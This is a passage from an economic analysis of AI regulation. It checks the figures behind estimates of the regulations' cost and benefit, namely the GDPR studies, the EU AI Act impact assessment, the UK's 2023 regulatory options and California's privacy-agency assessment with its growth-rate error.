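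It also estimates that a twelve-month delay costs an average firm $313,000 in lost savings. It multiplies operating expenses of $1.75 million by four shares: firms that save money with AI (85%), firms that face delays (60%), savings that depend on the delayed models (50%) and savings that firms can't recover by other means (70%). The formula omits the size of the saving. The median saving in the same survey was 8.9% of costs, and including it cuts the estimate to about $28,000.

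*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), by contrast, presents patent data as evidence against the claim that the EU's AI Act suppressed innovation. It compares European patent applications before and after three large packages of EU rules, and finds that AI applications grew by 98% from the EU and 79% from the United States. But the "after" period is the single year 2021, when the Act was only a proposal, and applications from the rest of the world grew by 102%. The EU was also subsidising AI research and chips at the time. Patents measure invention, whereas most of the gain in the forecasts comes from firms using AI that somebody else invented.

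Tomić and Dragičević also attribute only 1.7% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States to regulation. Their measure is an OECD index of how strictly countries regulate product markets in general, so it can't isolate the effect of a digital law.

Comparisons of adoption rates between countries are even weaker evidence. In a student thesis, Ion compared France with Britain and found AI adoption 35 percentage points lower where an AI policy was in force. Only 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, so an effect of that size would mean the Act had prevented almost two-thirds of adoption in about a year. Gizchina's *AI is affecting productivity and jobs in Europe* (2026) reports that Sweden and the Netherlands match American adoption rates, while few firms use AI in Romania, which is subject to the same EU rules. Differences that large between countries under one law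 must have other causes, though the law could still be reducing adoption in all of them.

Some of the cost may come from overlap between laws. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief, concludes that firms struggle most with overlapping EU rules, for instance between the AI Act and the law on medical devices, and less with the Act itself. The study behind it, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, is based on 15 interviews and a workshop. If the brief is right, s depends partly on the laws already in place, and the same AI rule would cost more in a heavily regulated sector than in a lightly regulated one.

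### What happened after the GDPR

The best-studied precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It restricts how organisations may use personal data, requires them to document that use and allows fines of up to 4% of annual revenue. Like a broad AI law, it covers firms in nearly every industry.

American venture investment in the EU fell after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), which summarizes a working paper by Jian Jia and colleagues on 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019. The monthly number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to deals in the United States, and the amount invested fell by 13%, or about $1.6 billion a year. Start-ups that handled a lot of data or had never raised money before lost the most. Deals by European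 investors did not fall by a statistically significant amount, and the decline in American investment eased over time.

The effect on phone apps looks much larger. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47%. Janßen and colleagues used an economic model of the market to estimate that consumers would lose 32% of the value they get from apps in the long run.

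Many of the apps that vanished probably had few users. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the total. Developers evidently could not tell beforehand which apps would succeed, so the law kept out good apps along with bad ones. If new uses of AI are equally unpredictable, the 16% fall in managers' plans could mean losing far more than 2.6% of the value.

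The GDPR applies to developers anywhere in the world who handle EU residents' data, so Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected group of apps for comparison. They compared the app store before and after the law took effect, so their estimate includes the effects of anything else that changed there in 2018.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) compares EU firms with similar US firms. After the GDPR, the EU firms came to store 26% less data and process 15% less than the US firms, as if the law had raised the price of data by 22%. Their production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data was a small part of their spending. Dividing that rise by 22% suggests that data made up roughly 0.5% to 3% of costs. A rule that raised the price of AI by 22% would also add little to most firms' costs today, but it would add about 2.2% if AI grew to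 10% of their costs.

The law also helped large suppliers, at least for a while. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology companies that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these companies for EU visitors and tended to keep the biggest, including Google's, so concentration in the market rose by 17%. Both effects had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising.

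Over the same two years, the GDPR left average production costs almost unchanged but may have reduced app users' benefit by a third. An analyst's estimate of the law's effect therefore depends largely on which study they choose. Apps were unusually exposed because advertising brought in just over two-thirds of their revenue, and the law made targeted advertising harder. Requiring AI developers to test for dangerous abilities takes away no comparable source of income. A rule on software that ranks job applicants is more like the GDPR, because it limits what firms may do with personal data.

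These figures are estimates of C and s × G. They don't include the value of the privacy people gained, so they can't show whether the GDPR was worth it.

### When rules increase use

Some rules may raise AI use, which lowers s. A law that settles who is liable for a diagnostic tool's mistakes could lead a hospital to buy the tool. Customers may also be more willing to deal with AI that somebody has checked.

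Brennan, Gibbons and colleagues (2025) make the most developed case for legal certainty in *AI, Productivity, and Australia's Choice of Regulatory Framework*, a report from two Australian research groups, the e61 Institute and the Human Technology Institute. They argue that firms can't easily recover what they spend on training and reorganisation, so they gain by waiting when the rules might change. If many firms wait, AI spreads slowly. Research on investment in general supports this argument by showing that firms hire and invest less when policy is uncertain.

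Brennan and colleagues conclude that having no AI rules also creates uncertainty, because state governments may pass conflicting laws or a scandal may prompt a hasty one. They think detailed AI-specific laws go out of date too quickly to provide lasting certainty, and prefer to apply existing, technology-neutral law with better guidance. The managers' survey fits poorly with that view, since reminders of this kind of law put managers off AI at least as much as a new AI law did. Lee and colleagues attribute the reaction to uncertainty about how old laws apply to AI, which would support better guidance but also clear new rules.

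The Australian report does not estimate how much regulatory certainty would increase AI use. It cites evidence that an increase in uncertainty does more harm than an equal decrease does good. If a government creates uncertainty for firms for three years while it drafts a law, passing the law may therefore not make up for the harm.

Some evidence comes from another industry. Soares (2026) compared European cryptocurrency companies with similar ones in California, Hong Kong and Singapore, and found that the EU's regulation of crypto-assets raised quarterly venture funding by 7% to 9%. The whole gain went to late-stage companies, while early-stage funding did not change significantly. American regulators were suing several crypto companies during those years, which may have made Europe look better by comparison. Crypto companies also had more to gain from legal recognition than an ordinary firm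 buying a chatbot.

Current evidence makes it reasonable to believe that clear rules increase AI use in areas such as medicine and banking, where buyers worry about liability. A specific number for the whole economy would be hard to defend, although the British government has produced one, which the next section examines.

### Delay, permanent loss and relocation

A claim that a rule reduces AI use may mean that the use happens later, never happens, or happens in another country. These outcomes have very different values in a cost-benefit analysis. The table shows the loss if a rule affects uses that make up a tenth of AI's economic gain, at a 3% discount rate.

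| Effect on a tenth of AI's gain | Loss to the country with the rule | Loss to the world |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives one year late | 0.29% of G | 0.29% of G |
| Never arrives | 10% of G | 10% of G |
| Suppliers move abroad but still serve customers at home | 2% of G, if suppliers keep a fifth of the value | Close to zero |

A permanent loss costs 34 times as much as a one-year delay, so an analyst needs to know which one a study has found. The venture capital figures look mostly like relocation with some delay, because American investors could fund American start-ups instead, and their investment in Europe later partly recovered. The European companies that went without funding in 2018 may still be a permanent loss.

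The gap in data use between European and American firms kept widening and reached about 35% seven quarters after the law took effect, according to NBER's *Firm Responses to the EU's Data Privacy Requirements*, another summary of Demirer and colleagues' work. The fall in data use doesn't look like a delay, because the gap should have begun to close if firms had only needed time to adjust.

Surveys of businesses tend to mix the three. Part of the App Association's estimate is revenue that firms lost when delays drove clients away. Most of those clients presumably bought from a competitor, perhaps one in the same country, in which case the economy lost much less than the firms did.

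Moving abroad helps companies avoid the AI Act less than campaigners suggest, because the Act applies to any company whose models or systems reach users in the EU. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, a critical article for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, notes that American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic. An American developer can avoid the Act only by keeping a product out of Europe, or delay complying by launching it there later, and European users then lose the benefit too. Tomić and Dragičević report that Meta and Apple have blamed EU regulation when releasing AI models and features.

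They also tested whether AI researchers leave Europe, and found 22 to 47 more patents a year with American inventors and European owners than with European inventors and American owners. But they classify inventors by residence, so a French engineer who moves to California and joins Google counts as an American inventor at an American company. The test therefore misses the emigration that critics have in mind.

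### Developers and users

The AI Act puts stricter duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations (a measure of the computing used), and Nagrath says about 12 developers have probably trained models above that threshold. The Act also regulates AI systems in sensitive areas such as employment, education and health care, which affects a large number of suppliers and users. There is no reason to expect s to be the same for both sets of rules.

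When a rule applies to AI users, each one decides whether AI is still worth using, and much of the cost of complying is the same whatever the size of the firm. Suppose AI saves a firm 2.5% of its wage bill and compliance costs $7,000 a year. A firm with four employees on $60,000 each would save only $6,000, so it gives up AI. A firm with 400 employees at the same wage saves $600,000 and has little reason to stop. This may be why small firms reacted most strongly in the managers' survey, and it is an argument for exempting them. The amount that large firms pay to comply belongs in C. Only the savings that small firms give up belong in s, because including compliance spending there as well would count it twice.

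A rule on frontier developers affects users mainly through the release dates of new models. If testing delayed every release by one month, AI's whole gain would arrive a month late, reducing its present value by 0.25% at a 3% discount rate. The true loss would probably be smaller, because developers can run some tests during training and users keep the previous model while they wait.

These differences can decide whether a rule passes. In the example that opened the analysis, the rule had a surplus of $8 billion before forgone gains, so under the $1,600 billion forecast it passes only if s is below 0.5%. If the rule delays frontier models by one month, it costs $4 billion and passes. A law that made every firm drop its least valuable 16% of uses would cost about $42 billion and fail. The broad law would need to prevent far more harm to pass, which it might do because it also covers harms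 that frontier testing would miss, such as discrimination in hiring.

A narrow law can still have a large s if it stops a release altogether. Under the AI Act, the highest fines reach 7% of a company's worldwide revenue. Nagrath notes that Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, so its maximum fine would be nearly $20 billion, more than the roughly $13 billion a year it projected from AI. A company facing a fine that large might decide that a market isn't worth the risk. If one developer left, most of its customers could switch to a rival, and s would stay small. If several leading developers left together, a law that binds a dozen companies could cost as much as one that binds every firm in the economy.

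## Official impact assessments in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Commission assessed its proposed AI Act in 2021, and the British government assessed three ways of regulating AI in 2023. Officials needed values for compliance cost (C), forgone gain (s × G) and prevented harm (r × H) before anyone had measured most of them. They put nearly all their effort into estimating C. Both assessments used cost figures from the same study, but their totals are hard to reconcile.

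### How the Commission reached €100 million to €500 million

The AI Act places its main duties on suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) compared five options, from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for every AI system. The Commission preferred mandatory requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes for the rest.

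The cost figures came from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies wrote for the Commission. The researchers broke each legal duty into activities, estimated how long each activity would take and multiplied the hours by a standard wage. The table shows the results for an average system, which they assumed costs €170,000 to develop.

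| Duty | Cost per system | Who pays | In the Commission's total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of training data | €2,763 | Supplier | Yes |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Supplier | Yes |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Supplier | Yes |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Supplier | No |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | User | No |

The Commission left out robustness because a competent firm already tests whether its product works, and human oversight because the user pays for it. The other three duties cost about €10,800. The Commission expected firms to do about a third of that work anyway, which leaves €6,000 to €7,000 per system, or 4% to 5% of the development cost after some rounding up. It then applied that percentage to the highest forecast of EU investment in AI for 2025, about €65 billion, and to the share of systems that would be high-risk:

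€65 billion × 4–5% × 5–15% ≈ €130 million to €490 million

The Commission rounded this to €100 million to €500 million. Checks by outside assessors would add about €100 million.

The share of high-risk systems has the weakest support of the three factors. Legislators had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses, so the European Commission reasoned that a category meant for exceptional cases should cover no more than 5% to 15% of systems. The total is a cost for the single year 2025, but the Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) gives it as a cost "by 2025", which can easily be misread as a running total.

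The European Commission's baseline probably makes the AI Act look more expensive than it is. The baseline assumes no national AI laws, although the Commission predicted that member states would pass such laws if the EU did nothing. Complying with several conflicting laws could cost firms at least as much as complying with the Act.

Leaving out human oversight has the opposite effect. At €170,000 each, €65 billion pays for about 380,000 systems, of which 19,000 to 57,000 would be high-risk. The Commission estimated that oversight costs €5,000 to €8,000 a year where a system needs it. If every high-risk system built in 2025 had one user paying for oversight, the cost would be roughly €100 million to €460 million a year, about as much as the published total. The total also excludes the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which legislators added after the Commission had finished its assessment.

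### Benefits in words

The European Commission did not put a monetary value on the harm the AI Act would prevent. It described the benefits as fewer deaths and injuries, less discrimination in hiring and better enforcement of fundamental rights, and scored each option from "0" (the same as the baseline) to "+++" (much better). It rejected mandatory requirements for all AI systems as disproportionate, because compliance would cost about €3 billion in 2025 and add little protection. This judgment is reasonable if the additional systems these requirements would have covered are low-risk, but the scores don't show whether the extra protection is worth €50 million or €5 billion.

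The Commission treated forgone gains in the same way. It said that compliance makes AI projects more expensive, while trust and legal certainty bring in customers, and that the overall impact "will depend on the balance of these two factors", but it didn't estimate that balance. A footnote cites a European Parliament research service estimate that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030. Counting 1% of that as a benefit would have added €2.9 billion, about six times the highest estimate of compliance costs. The Commission was right to leave the figure out of its totals, because the figure compares a common framework with differing national laws, and the Commission's baseline included no such laws.

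The Commission openly accepted an economic loss in one hypothetical case, in which recruitment software would be profitable only if the supplier didn't have to stop it from discriminating against women. The Commission wrote that the right not to suffer discrimination would then prevail over the lost economic activity. An official who reasons this way doesn't need to put a money value on the right, but should still want to know how much protecting it costs.

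### The €31 billion estimate

Mueller soon published a much higher estimate than the Commission's. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. News headlines put the cost at $36 billion.

Mueller's figure came from the same supporting study. The five duties in the table above cost €29,277 in total, which is 17% of €170,000. The Commission's higher forecast of AI investment in the EU totals €182 billion for 2021 to 2025, and 17% of that is €31 billion.

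*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), by the same team as the study, argues that this calculation contained two errors. The calculation applied the 17% to all AI investment, although the main duties cover only high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total. It also applied the 17% to every firm, although that figure is only for firms that do not already meet any of the requirements. The table makes one correction at a time, using the Commission's figures.

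| Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|
| 17% of all AI investment, 2021–2025 | €30.9 billion |
| Only the 10% of investment that is high-risk | €3.1 billion |
| 4.5% per system instead of 17% | €0.8 billion |
| 2025 alone instead of five years | €0.3 billion |

The first correction accounts for most of the difference, and CEPS is clearly right about it. The second is weaker because lowering the rate from 17% to 4.5% removes the cost of human oversight, which somebody still has to pay, along with the cost of work firms already do. Including oversight raises the rate to about 9% and the five-year cost to €1.7 billion, which is still only about 5% of Mueller's figure.

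The predicted fall in investment has a similar problem. If 10% of AI investment is high-risk, total investment could fall by almost 20% only if every high-risk project stopped and the law also discouraged firms it doesn't cover from investing. The law may discourage some of those firms, since most of the American managers who cut their AI plans after reading about a proposed law ran firms that it would have exempted. But nobody has shown an effect nearly as large as the prediction requires.

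Mueller had a better point about small firms, although his number was too high. He wrote that one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000. CEPS replied that a quality management system (a firm's documented procedures for controlling its products) costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, and that a firm that already has one doesn't pay the set-up cost again. But a start-up may well not have one, and even €193,000 is more than the €174,000 of value that an average small or medium-sized European firm adds in a year, according to the Commission. The Commission's estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 per AI system doesn't include this expense. If a thousand firms had to set up a quality management system, they would spend €193 million to €330 million, about as much as the Commission's estimate for the whole EU in 2025.

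Both sides' figures are forecasts. The high-risk rules were not due to apply until August 2026, so no supplier had a legal duty to spend any of this money by 2025.

### Investment that nobody makes

In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the Parliament's own assessment unit to prepare a substitute for the Commission's assessment, partly because the Commission had not counted the investment that the Act would deter small firms from making.

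This omission can make a harmful law look cheap. The Commission's method multiplies a cost per system by the number of systems, so it records no cost for systems that are never built. Suppose that suppliers would have invested €6.6 billion in high-risk systems in 2025 and spent €300 million on compliance, and that the Act deters a third of them. Recorded compliance cost falls to €200 million. If the missing systems would have returned 20% above their cost, Europe also loses €440 million. The total cost is then €640 million, more than double the original €300 million, but the Commission's method records only the €200 million.

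In this example, cancelling €2.2 billion of investment causes a loss of only €440 million, because firms can spend the money on something else. The Commission expected some suppliers to move their investment to uses outside the Act's scope, but neither it nor Voss quantified this effect.

Voss also questioned the 10% share, quoting the supporting study's statement that the actual proportion "is unknown" and noting that sectors with high-risk uses make up as much as 35% of the European economy. Mueller had used the same figure, and CEPS had answered that the Act covers particular uses within a sector, which in education means systems that assess students or decide who gets a place. A share of 35% would raise the Commission's figure for 2025 to about €1 billion. Voss's complaint that the study's hourly wage of €32 was too low matters less, because every entry is hours multiplied by wages, so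 even doubling the wage would only double the total.

### The 2025 proposal to simplify the Act

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It expected them to save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, according to a briefing for the European Parliament's research service (Niestadt, 2026). More than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from dropping firms' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. Delaying the high-risk rules would save €68 million to €204 million, and giving somewhat larger firms the simplified treatment that small ones receive would save €2.5 million.

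The largest saving comes from a duty that was not among the five the Commission had costed in 2021. The range of estimated savings from the delay probably comes from the Commission's earlier guess that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk, since the top of each range is three times the bottom. The Commission also conceded that some of its 2021 cost estimates might be too low, which would make the savings from the delay larger than it stated.

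The Commission prepared no separate impact assessment for the amendments, saying they were "technical in nature". The Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticises the Commission for counting savings but not costs, comparing no alternatives and ignoring the risk to people while the high-risk rules are delayed. One amendment would end the duty to register systems that their suppliers have judged not to be high-risk. It would save €100 per company and €148,500 a year in total, but authorities and the public would lose a record that helps them check those judgments. Firms that had already prepared for August 2026 might have to adapt again.

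The Commission put no money value on harm in its 2021 assessment and never added one, so its figures showed only costs for the Act and only savings from delaying it. The saving on staff training is also incomplete, because a firm that stops training people saves the fee but loses whatever the training was worth. Delors Centre researchers doubt that governments could take over the training without spending more themselves.

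The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once technical standards were available. The Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament's committees preferred fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Both also restored a simpler form of registration, and the committees wanted firms to keep supporting their staff's understanding of AI. The Parliament agreed its position on 26 March 2026 and began talks with the Council that day, with a last session planned for 28 April. The rules would still start on 2 August 2026 unless the amendments became law before then. Both institutions therefore backed a delay of 16 to 24 months before anyone had estimated how much harm the rules would have prevented in that time.

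### Britain's three options

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) accompanied a government policy paper on AI. It compared three options with a baseline in which the UK changes nothing and the EU adopts the AI Act as drafted in 2021. Under option 1, existing regulators would apply a set of AI principles voluntarily. Under option 2, they would have a legal duty to take the principles into account, and a central team would coordinate the regulators. Option 3 would create a new AI regulator and impose requirements like those of the EU Act.

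| Option | Costs over ten years | Monetised benefits | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary principles | £203.4 million | £35.9 million | −£167.6 million |
| 2. Legal duty on regulators | £387.0 million | £35.9 million | −£351.1 million |
| 3. New regulator and requirements | £7,566.7 million | £56.7 million | −£7,510.1 million |

The government preferred option 2. On the monetised figures alone, doing nothing ranks first and option 2 ranks third out of four, so the government must have chosen option 2 for its unmonetised effects. The Department rated these effects "low", "medium" or "high", and it rated the reduction in risks and harms as low for option 1, medium for option 2 and high for option 3.

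Compliance makes up £6.7 billion of option 3's cost, and about nine-tenths of that falls on businesses that use AI in their work. The Department assumed that 40% of these businesses would have to comply, because about that share build their AI in-house, and that each would pay half of what an AI company pays. On a scale of green, amber and red, it rated its confidence in both assumptions as red, with the comment "No evidence to support this estimate". If both shares were actually half as large, option 3 would cost about £4.5 billion less.

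### The trust calculation

All of the monetised benefits come from one idea, that regulation increases trust in AI and trust increases sales. Experts judged that options 1 and 2 would raise trust by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Only two of the five sources of perceived risk in the literature are relevant to regulation, so the Department counted 40% of the rise. A study of online shopping supplied a coefficient of 0.12 linking perceived risk to people's intention to buy. The Department multiplied the result by the AI industry's expected revenue in 2023 and by a 10% profit margin:

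0.05 × 40% × 0.12 × £11,232 million × 10% = £2.7 million

For option 3, the rise in trust is 0.08 points and the annual gain is £4.2 million. A second calculation, in which greater trust leads people to share more data and so makes AI firms more productive, adds £0.1 million a year.

The first three numbers multiply to a rise of 0.0024 points in people's stated intention to buy. The Department treats this as a 0.24% rise in sales, which is a mistake because points on a survey scale aren't percentages of revenue. The Department itself gives the shopping coefficient a red rating.

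Even if this calculation were accurate, it would measure the wrong thing for a safety rule. It estimates the extra profit of companies that sell AI, which is a small increase in AI's economic gain and so belongs in the term s × G, with s slightly below zero. It includes nothing for r × H, the harm prevented, although the Department names preventing harm as a key part of the case for acting and discusses future systems whose risks "could lead to human extinction or civilisational collapse".

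### How much harm would have to be prevented

The Department put a monetary value on one harm, workplace discrimination, in a case study that it left out of its totals. It started from a 2018 estimate that this discrimination cost the British economy £127 billion. It then assumed, without data for either percentage, that AI was responsible for 1% of that cost and that regulation would prevent 10% of AI's share. The resulting benefit is £127 million, which the Department rounded to "roughly £100m".

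The Department couldn't state what period the £127 billion covers because the original report was no longer online, and the period could change the result. If the £100 million is a single sum, options 1 and 2 still show a loss. If it is an annual benefit, it is worth about £830 million over ten years at the Department's 3.5% discount rate, and both options show a clear gain. Option 3 would still show a loss of £6.7 billion.

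Breakeven analysis, which works out how large an unknown benefit must be for a rule to be worth its cost, is a more useful way to read the table. Option 3 breaks even if it prevents £7.5 billion of harm over ten years, or about £900 million a year, which is about £13 a year for each person in Britain. If workplace discrimination were the only harm and AI caused 1% of it, regulation would have to prevent about 70% of AI's share, which isn't credible. To break even, Option 3 would also have to reduce other harms, such as accidents, fraud, privacy violations or a small chance of catastrophe. Option 2 breaks even if it prevents only about £42 million of harm a year, or 3% of AI's assumed share of discrimination.

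Ministers were choosing between these options, so the difference between them matters more than either total. Option 3 costs about £7.2 billion more than option 2 and would have to prevent about £860 million more harm each year to be the better choice. The ratings of "medium" and "high" don't show whether it would.

### Productivity and the sensitivity tests

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology discusses productivity in two paragraphs of its impact assessment. It notes that firms using AI tend to be more productive, and that regulation could reduce productivity by discouraging investment or raise it by increasing trust. It did not quantify the effect because it lacked evidence. The only forgone gain in the totals is the £484 million in profits that AI companies would lose under option 3 because their systems would be banned, and the totals leave out the loss to those companies'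 customers.

Elsewhere the Department estimated a large gain from better rules. It forecast that British businesses would spend £119 billion on AI and AI-related staff in 2025 in a central scenario and £139 billion in an optimistic one. If clearer regulation closed 10% to 20% of the gap, businesses would spend an extra £2 billion to £4 billion a year. That spending is a cost to those businesses, so only part of it could count as a benefit. At the Department's 10% profit margin, sellers would gain £200 million to £400 million a year, roughly a hundred times the £2.7 million in the trust calculation. The Department left the larger figure out of its totals, although including it would have turned option 2's loss into a substantial gain.

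A rough calculation shows how much properly counting forgone gains could matter. If the British economy is worth £2.7 trillion a year and gains from AI as Acemoglu forecasts, the gain over ten years, G, is about £130 billion. On Goldman Sachs' forecast, G is about £1.75 trillion if the gain arrives within the decade. If option 3 lost 1% of G, the harm it would have to prevent would rise from £900 million a year to £1.1 billion on Acemoglu's forecast and £3 billion on Goldman Sachs'.

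The Department tested some of its assumptions by changing them one at a time.

| Test | Option 2, net | Option 3, net |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | −£351 million | −£7.5 billion |
| Fewer businesses affected | −£261 million | −£4.4 billion |
| More businesses affected | −£519 million | −£10.5 billion |
| Twice as many AI systems per business | −£553 million | −£14.2 billion |
| A third of systems high-risk, instead of 8% | −£786 million | −£21.9 billion |
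| Smaller effect on trust | −£383 million | −£7.6 billion |
| Larger effect on trust | −£265 million | −£7.4 billion |

Every result is negative, and none of these tests could have made one positive, because they vary compliance costs and the trust effect but keep the harm prevented at zero. The assumed share of high-risk systems has the largest effect. The 33% figure comes from a survey of small firms about the EU Act, in which a third of respondents thought their systems might be high-risk. Respondents may have misread the draft or had a reason to exaggerate, but the EU's range of 5% to 15% was also a guess.

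The Department concluded that uncertainty about business costs was a reason not to adopt option 3. It did not test the possibility that the damage from AI would also be far larger than expected, which could be a reason to adopt the option.

### Two costs from one study

The two assessments have the same gaps.

| Part of the sum | EU, 2021 | UK, 2023, option 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost | €100–500 million in 2025, plus about €100 million for outside checks | £6.7 billion over ten years |
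| Forgone gain | In words | £484 million of lost profits; productivity in words |
| Extra AI use from greater trust | In words | £57 million |
| Harm prevented | In words, with plus signs | In words; one example outside the totals |

The British and EU estimates of compliance cost also differ widely, although this cost is supposed to be easy to estimate. The British figure for the first year, 2023, is £562 million. The Commission's highest figure for the whole EU in 2025 is €500 million, or £440 million at the exchange rate the Department used. Both estimates use costs per system from Renda and colleagues.

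The Commission and the Department used the study differently. The Commission estimated a cost of €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system by counting three duties and deducting the cost of what firms already do. The Department estimated £36,981 by counting all five duties and the conformity check (the procedure for showing that a system meets the rules), apparently without a deduction. It also included costs for businesses that build AI for their own use, and added £3,305 for each lower-risk system that deals directly with people. The Commission's figure covers only the systems that suppliers develop in a single year.

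If the cost per high-risk system is set at the Commission's figure of about £5,700 and every other British assumption is unchanged, option 3's compliance cost falls from £6.7 billion to about £2.7 billion. The harm it would have to prevent falls from £900 million a year to about £430 million.

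## California's assessment of its automated-decision rules

In August 2024 economists working for California's privacy regulator finished an assessment that went further than the European and British ones by putting a money value on prevented harm and running the results through a model of the whole state economy. They also made an arithmetic mistake of tens of billions of dollars a year. Consultants for the state's business lobby caught it, but their memo also contains a weak calculation.

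The California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created in 2020, proposed four sets of rules in one package. Businesses would have to audit their cybersecurity every year and assess the risks of handling personal data. If they used software to make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to, they would have to tell those people and let many of them opt out. The fourth set updated existing privacy rules. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* that the package would cover 52,326 California businesses and cost them $3.5 billion in the first year.

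| Rules | First-year cost | Cost in each later year | Monetised benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion | $308–615 million | Less cybercrime |
| Automated decisions | $835 million | $125–250 million | None |
| Updates to existing rules | $369 million | None | None |
| Risk assessments | $207 million | $31–62 million | Less cybercrime |

The automated-decision estimate depends on two guesses. Behnke and colleagues assumed that each business would need 240 to 360 hours of a software developer's time, costing $21,874 to $32,810. They didn't know how many of the 52,326 businesses used automated-decision software for the decisions the rules cover, so they averaged the costs for 25%, 50% and 100% of them.

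The only part of the package that regulates AI directly therefore had no monetised benefit. Taken alone, it would have shown a loss of $2 billion to $3 billion over ten years. The package as a whole showed a gain because the other rules were expected to reduce cybercrime.

### How $3.5 billion became $31 billion

Behnke and colleagues entered the direct costs and benefits into a model that simulates how spending, saving and hiring adjust across California's economy. In the simulation, investment fell by $31 billion, the state's output by $27 billion and employment by 98,000 jobs in the first year, 2027. By 2036 the effects had reversed, with 233,000 more jobs than in the baseline.

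The drop in investment is nine times the compliance cost that causes it. The state's finance department, which reviews such assessments, asked why. In its November 2024 notice of the proposed rules, the California Privacy Protection Agency replied that compliance lowers profits, which lowers saving, and that in the model, investment must match saving. That explains why investment falls, but not why it falls by so much. The agency conceded that it had "optimistically" assumed that businesses would reinvest the later savings in California.

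One business commenter, in a submission the California Privacy Protection Agency published, cited the model's peak loss of 126,000 jobs in 2030 but said the kind of savings it projects for later years "rarely materialize". Doubting the savings is reasonable, but the model calculates them and the job losses from the same link between profits and investment, so anyone who distrusts the model has little reason to cite its job losses.

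### The growth rate that didn't compound

The cybercrime benefit starts with losses that Californians reported to the FBI from seven kinds of crime between 2016 and 2023. Behnke and colleagues projected these forward and arrived at $105.2 billion a year by 2036 without the new rules. They assumed that victims report only 20% of losses, and that the rules would prevent 12.6% of the true total:

$105.2 billion ÷ 0.20 × 0.126 = $66.3 billion

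That was the benefit for 2036 alone. The total over ten years was $186 billion.

In *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, a memo for the California Chamber of Commerce, Genest and Williams (2024) found the mistake in the first number. Behnke and colleagues calculated an average growth rate by dividing the total percentage rise since 2016 by the number of years, but then compounded that rate annually.

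For example, the assessment gives 44.77% as the annual growth in losses from business email compromise, a scam in which criminals use a company's email to redirect payments. That figure is the total rise from 2016 to 2023, 358%, divided by eight. A 358% rise turns $100 of losses into $458, but 44.77% growth compounded over those seven years would turn $100 into $1,333. The correct average rate is 24.29%, the consultants' figure.

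| Email compromise, starting from $100 in 2016 | At 44.77% a year | At 24.29% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated for 2023 (actual: $458) | $1,333 | $458 |
| Projected for 2036 from the actual $458 | About $56,000 | About $7,700 |

The gap is even wider for corporate data breaches. At the assessment's annual growth rate of 66.11%, losses grow 733-fold between 2023 and 2036, compared with about 30-fold at the corrected rate of 30.04%. After correcting the rates for all seven crimes, Genest and Williams put the 2036 baseline at $9.2 billion instead of $105.2 billion.

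They are right about this, and it is the most important correction anyone made to the assessment. But they miscalculated the corrected saving for 2036. Keeping the other two assumptions, they put it at $6.7 billion, but $9.2 billion ÷ 0.20 × 0.126 is $5.8 billion. The California Department of Finance (2024) had told the agency that it "generally concurs with the methodology". It caught a wrong figure for state revenue, but none of its four queries concerned the growth rate of cybercrime.

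### What survives the correction

The Chamber publicised the "arithmetical error" when it filed its comments on the rules (CalChamber, 2025). The rules still have a net benefit after the error is corrected. If reported losses grow by about 25% a year to reach $9.2 billion in 2036, they total about $41 billion over the decade. Under the assessment's other assumptions, the rules would then save about $26 billion, compared with a ten-year cost of $9.7 billion.

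The result now depends on those other assumptions, which are poor. The 20% reporting rate comes from victims of a single ransomware gang, and Genest and Williams point out that ransomware made up about 1% of the losses in 2023. The rate also measures the share of crimes reported rather than the share of money lost, and people may be more likely to report large losses. If victims had reported every dollar they lost, the saving would be $5.2 billion and the package would fail the cost-benefit test.

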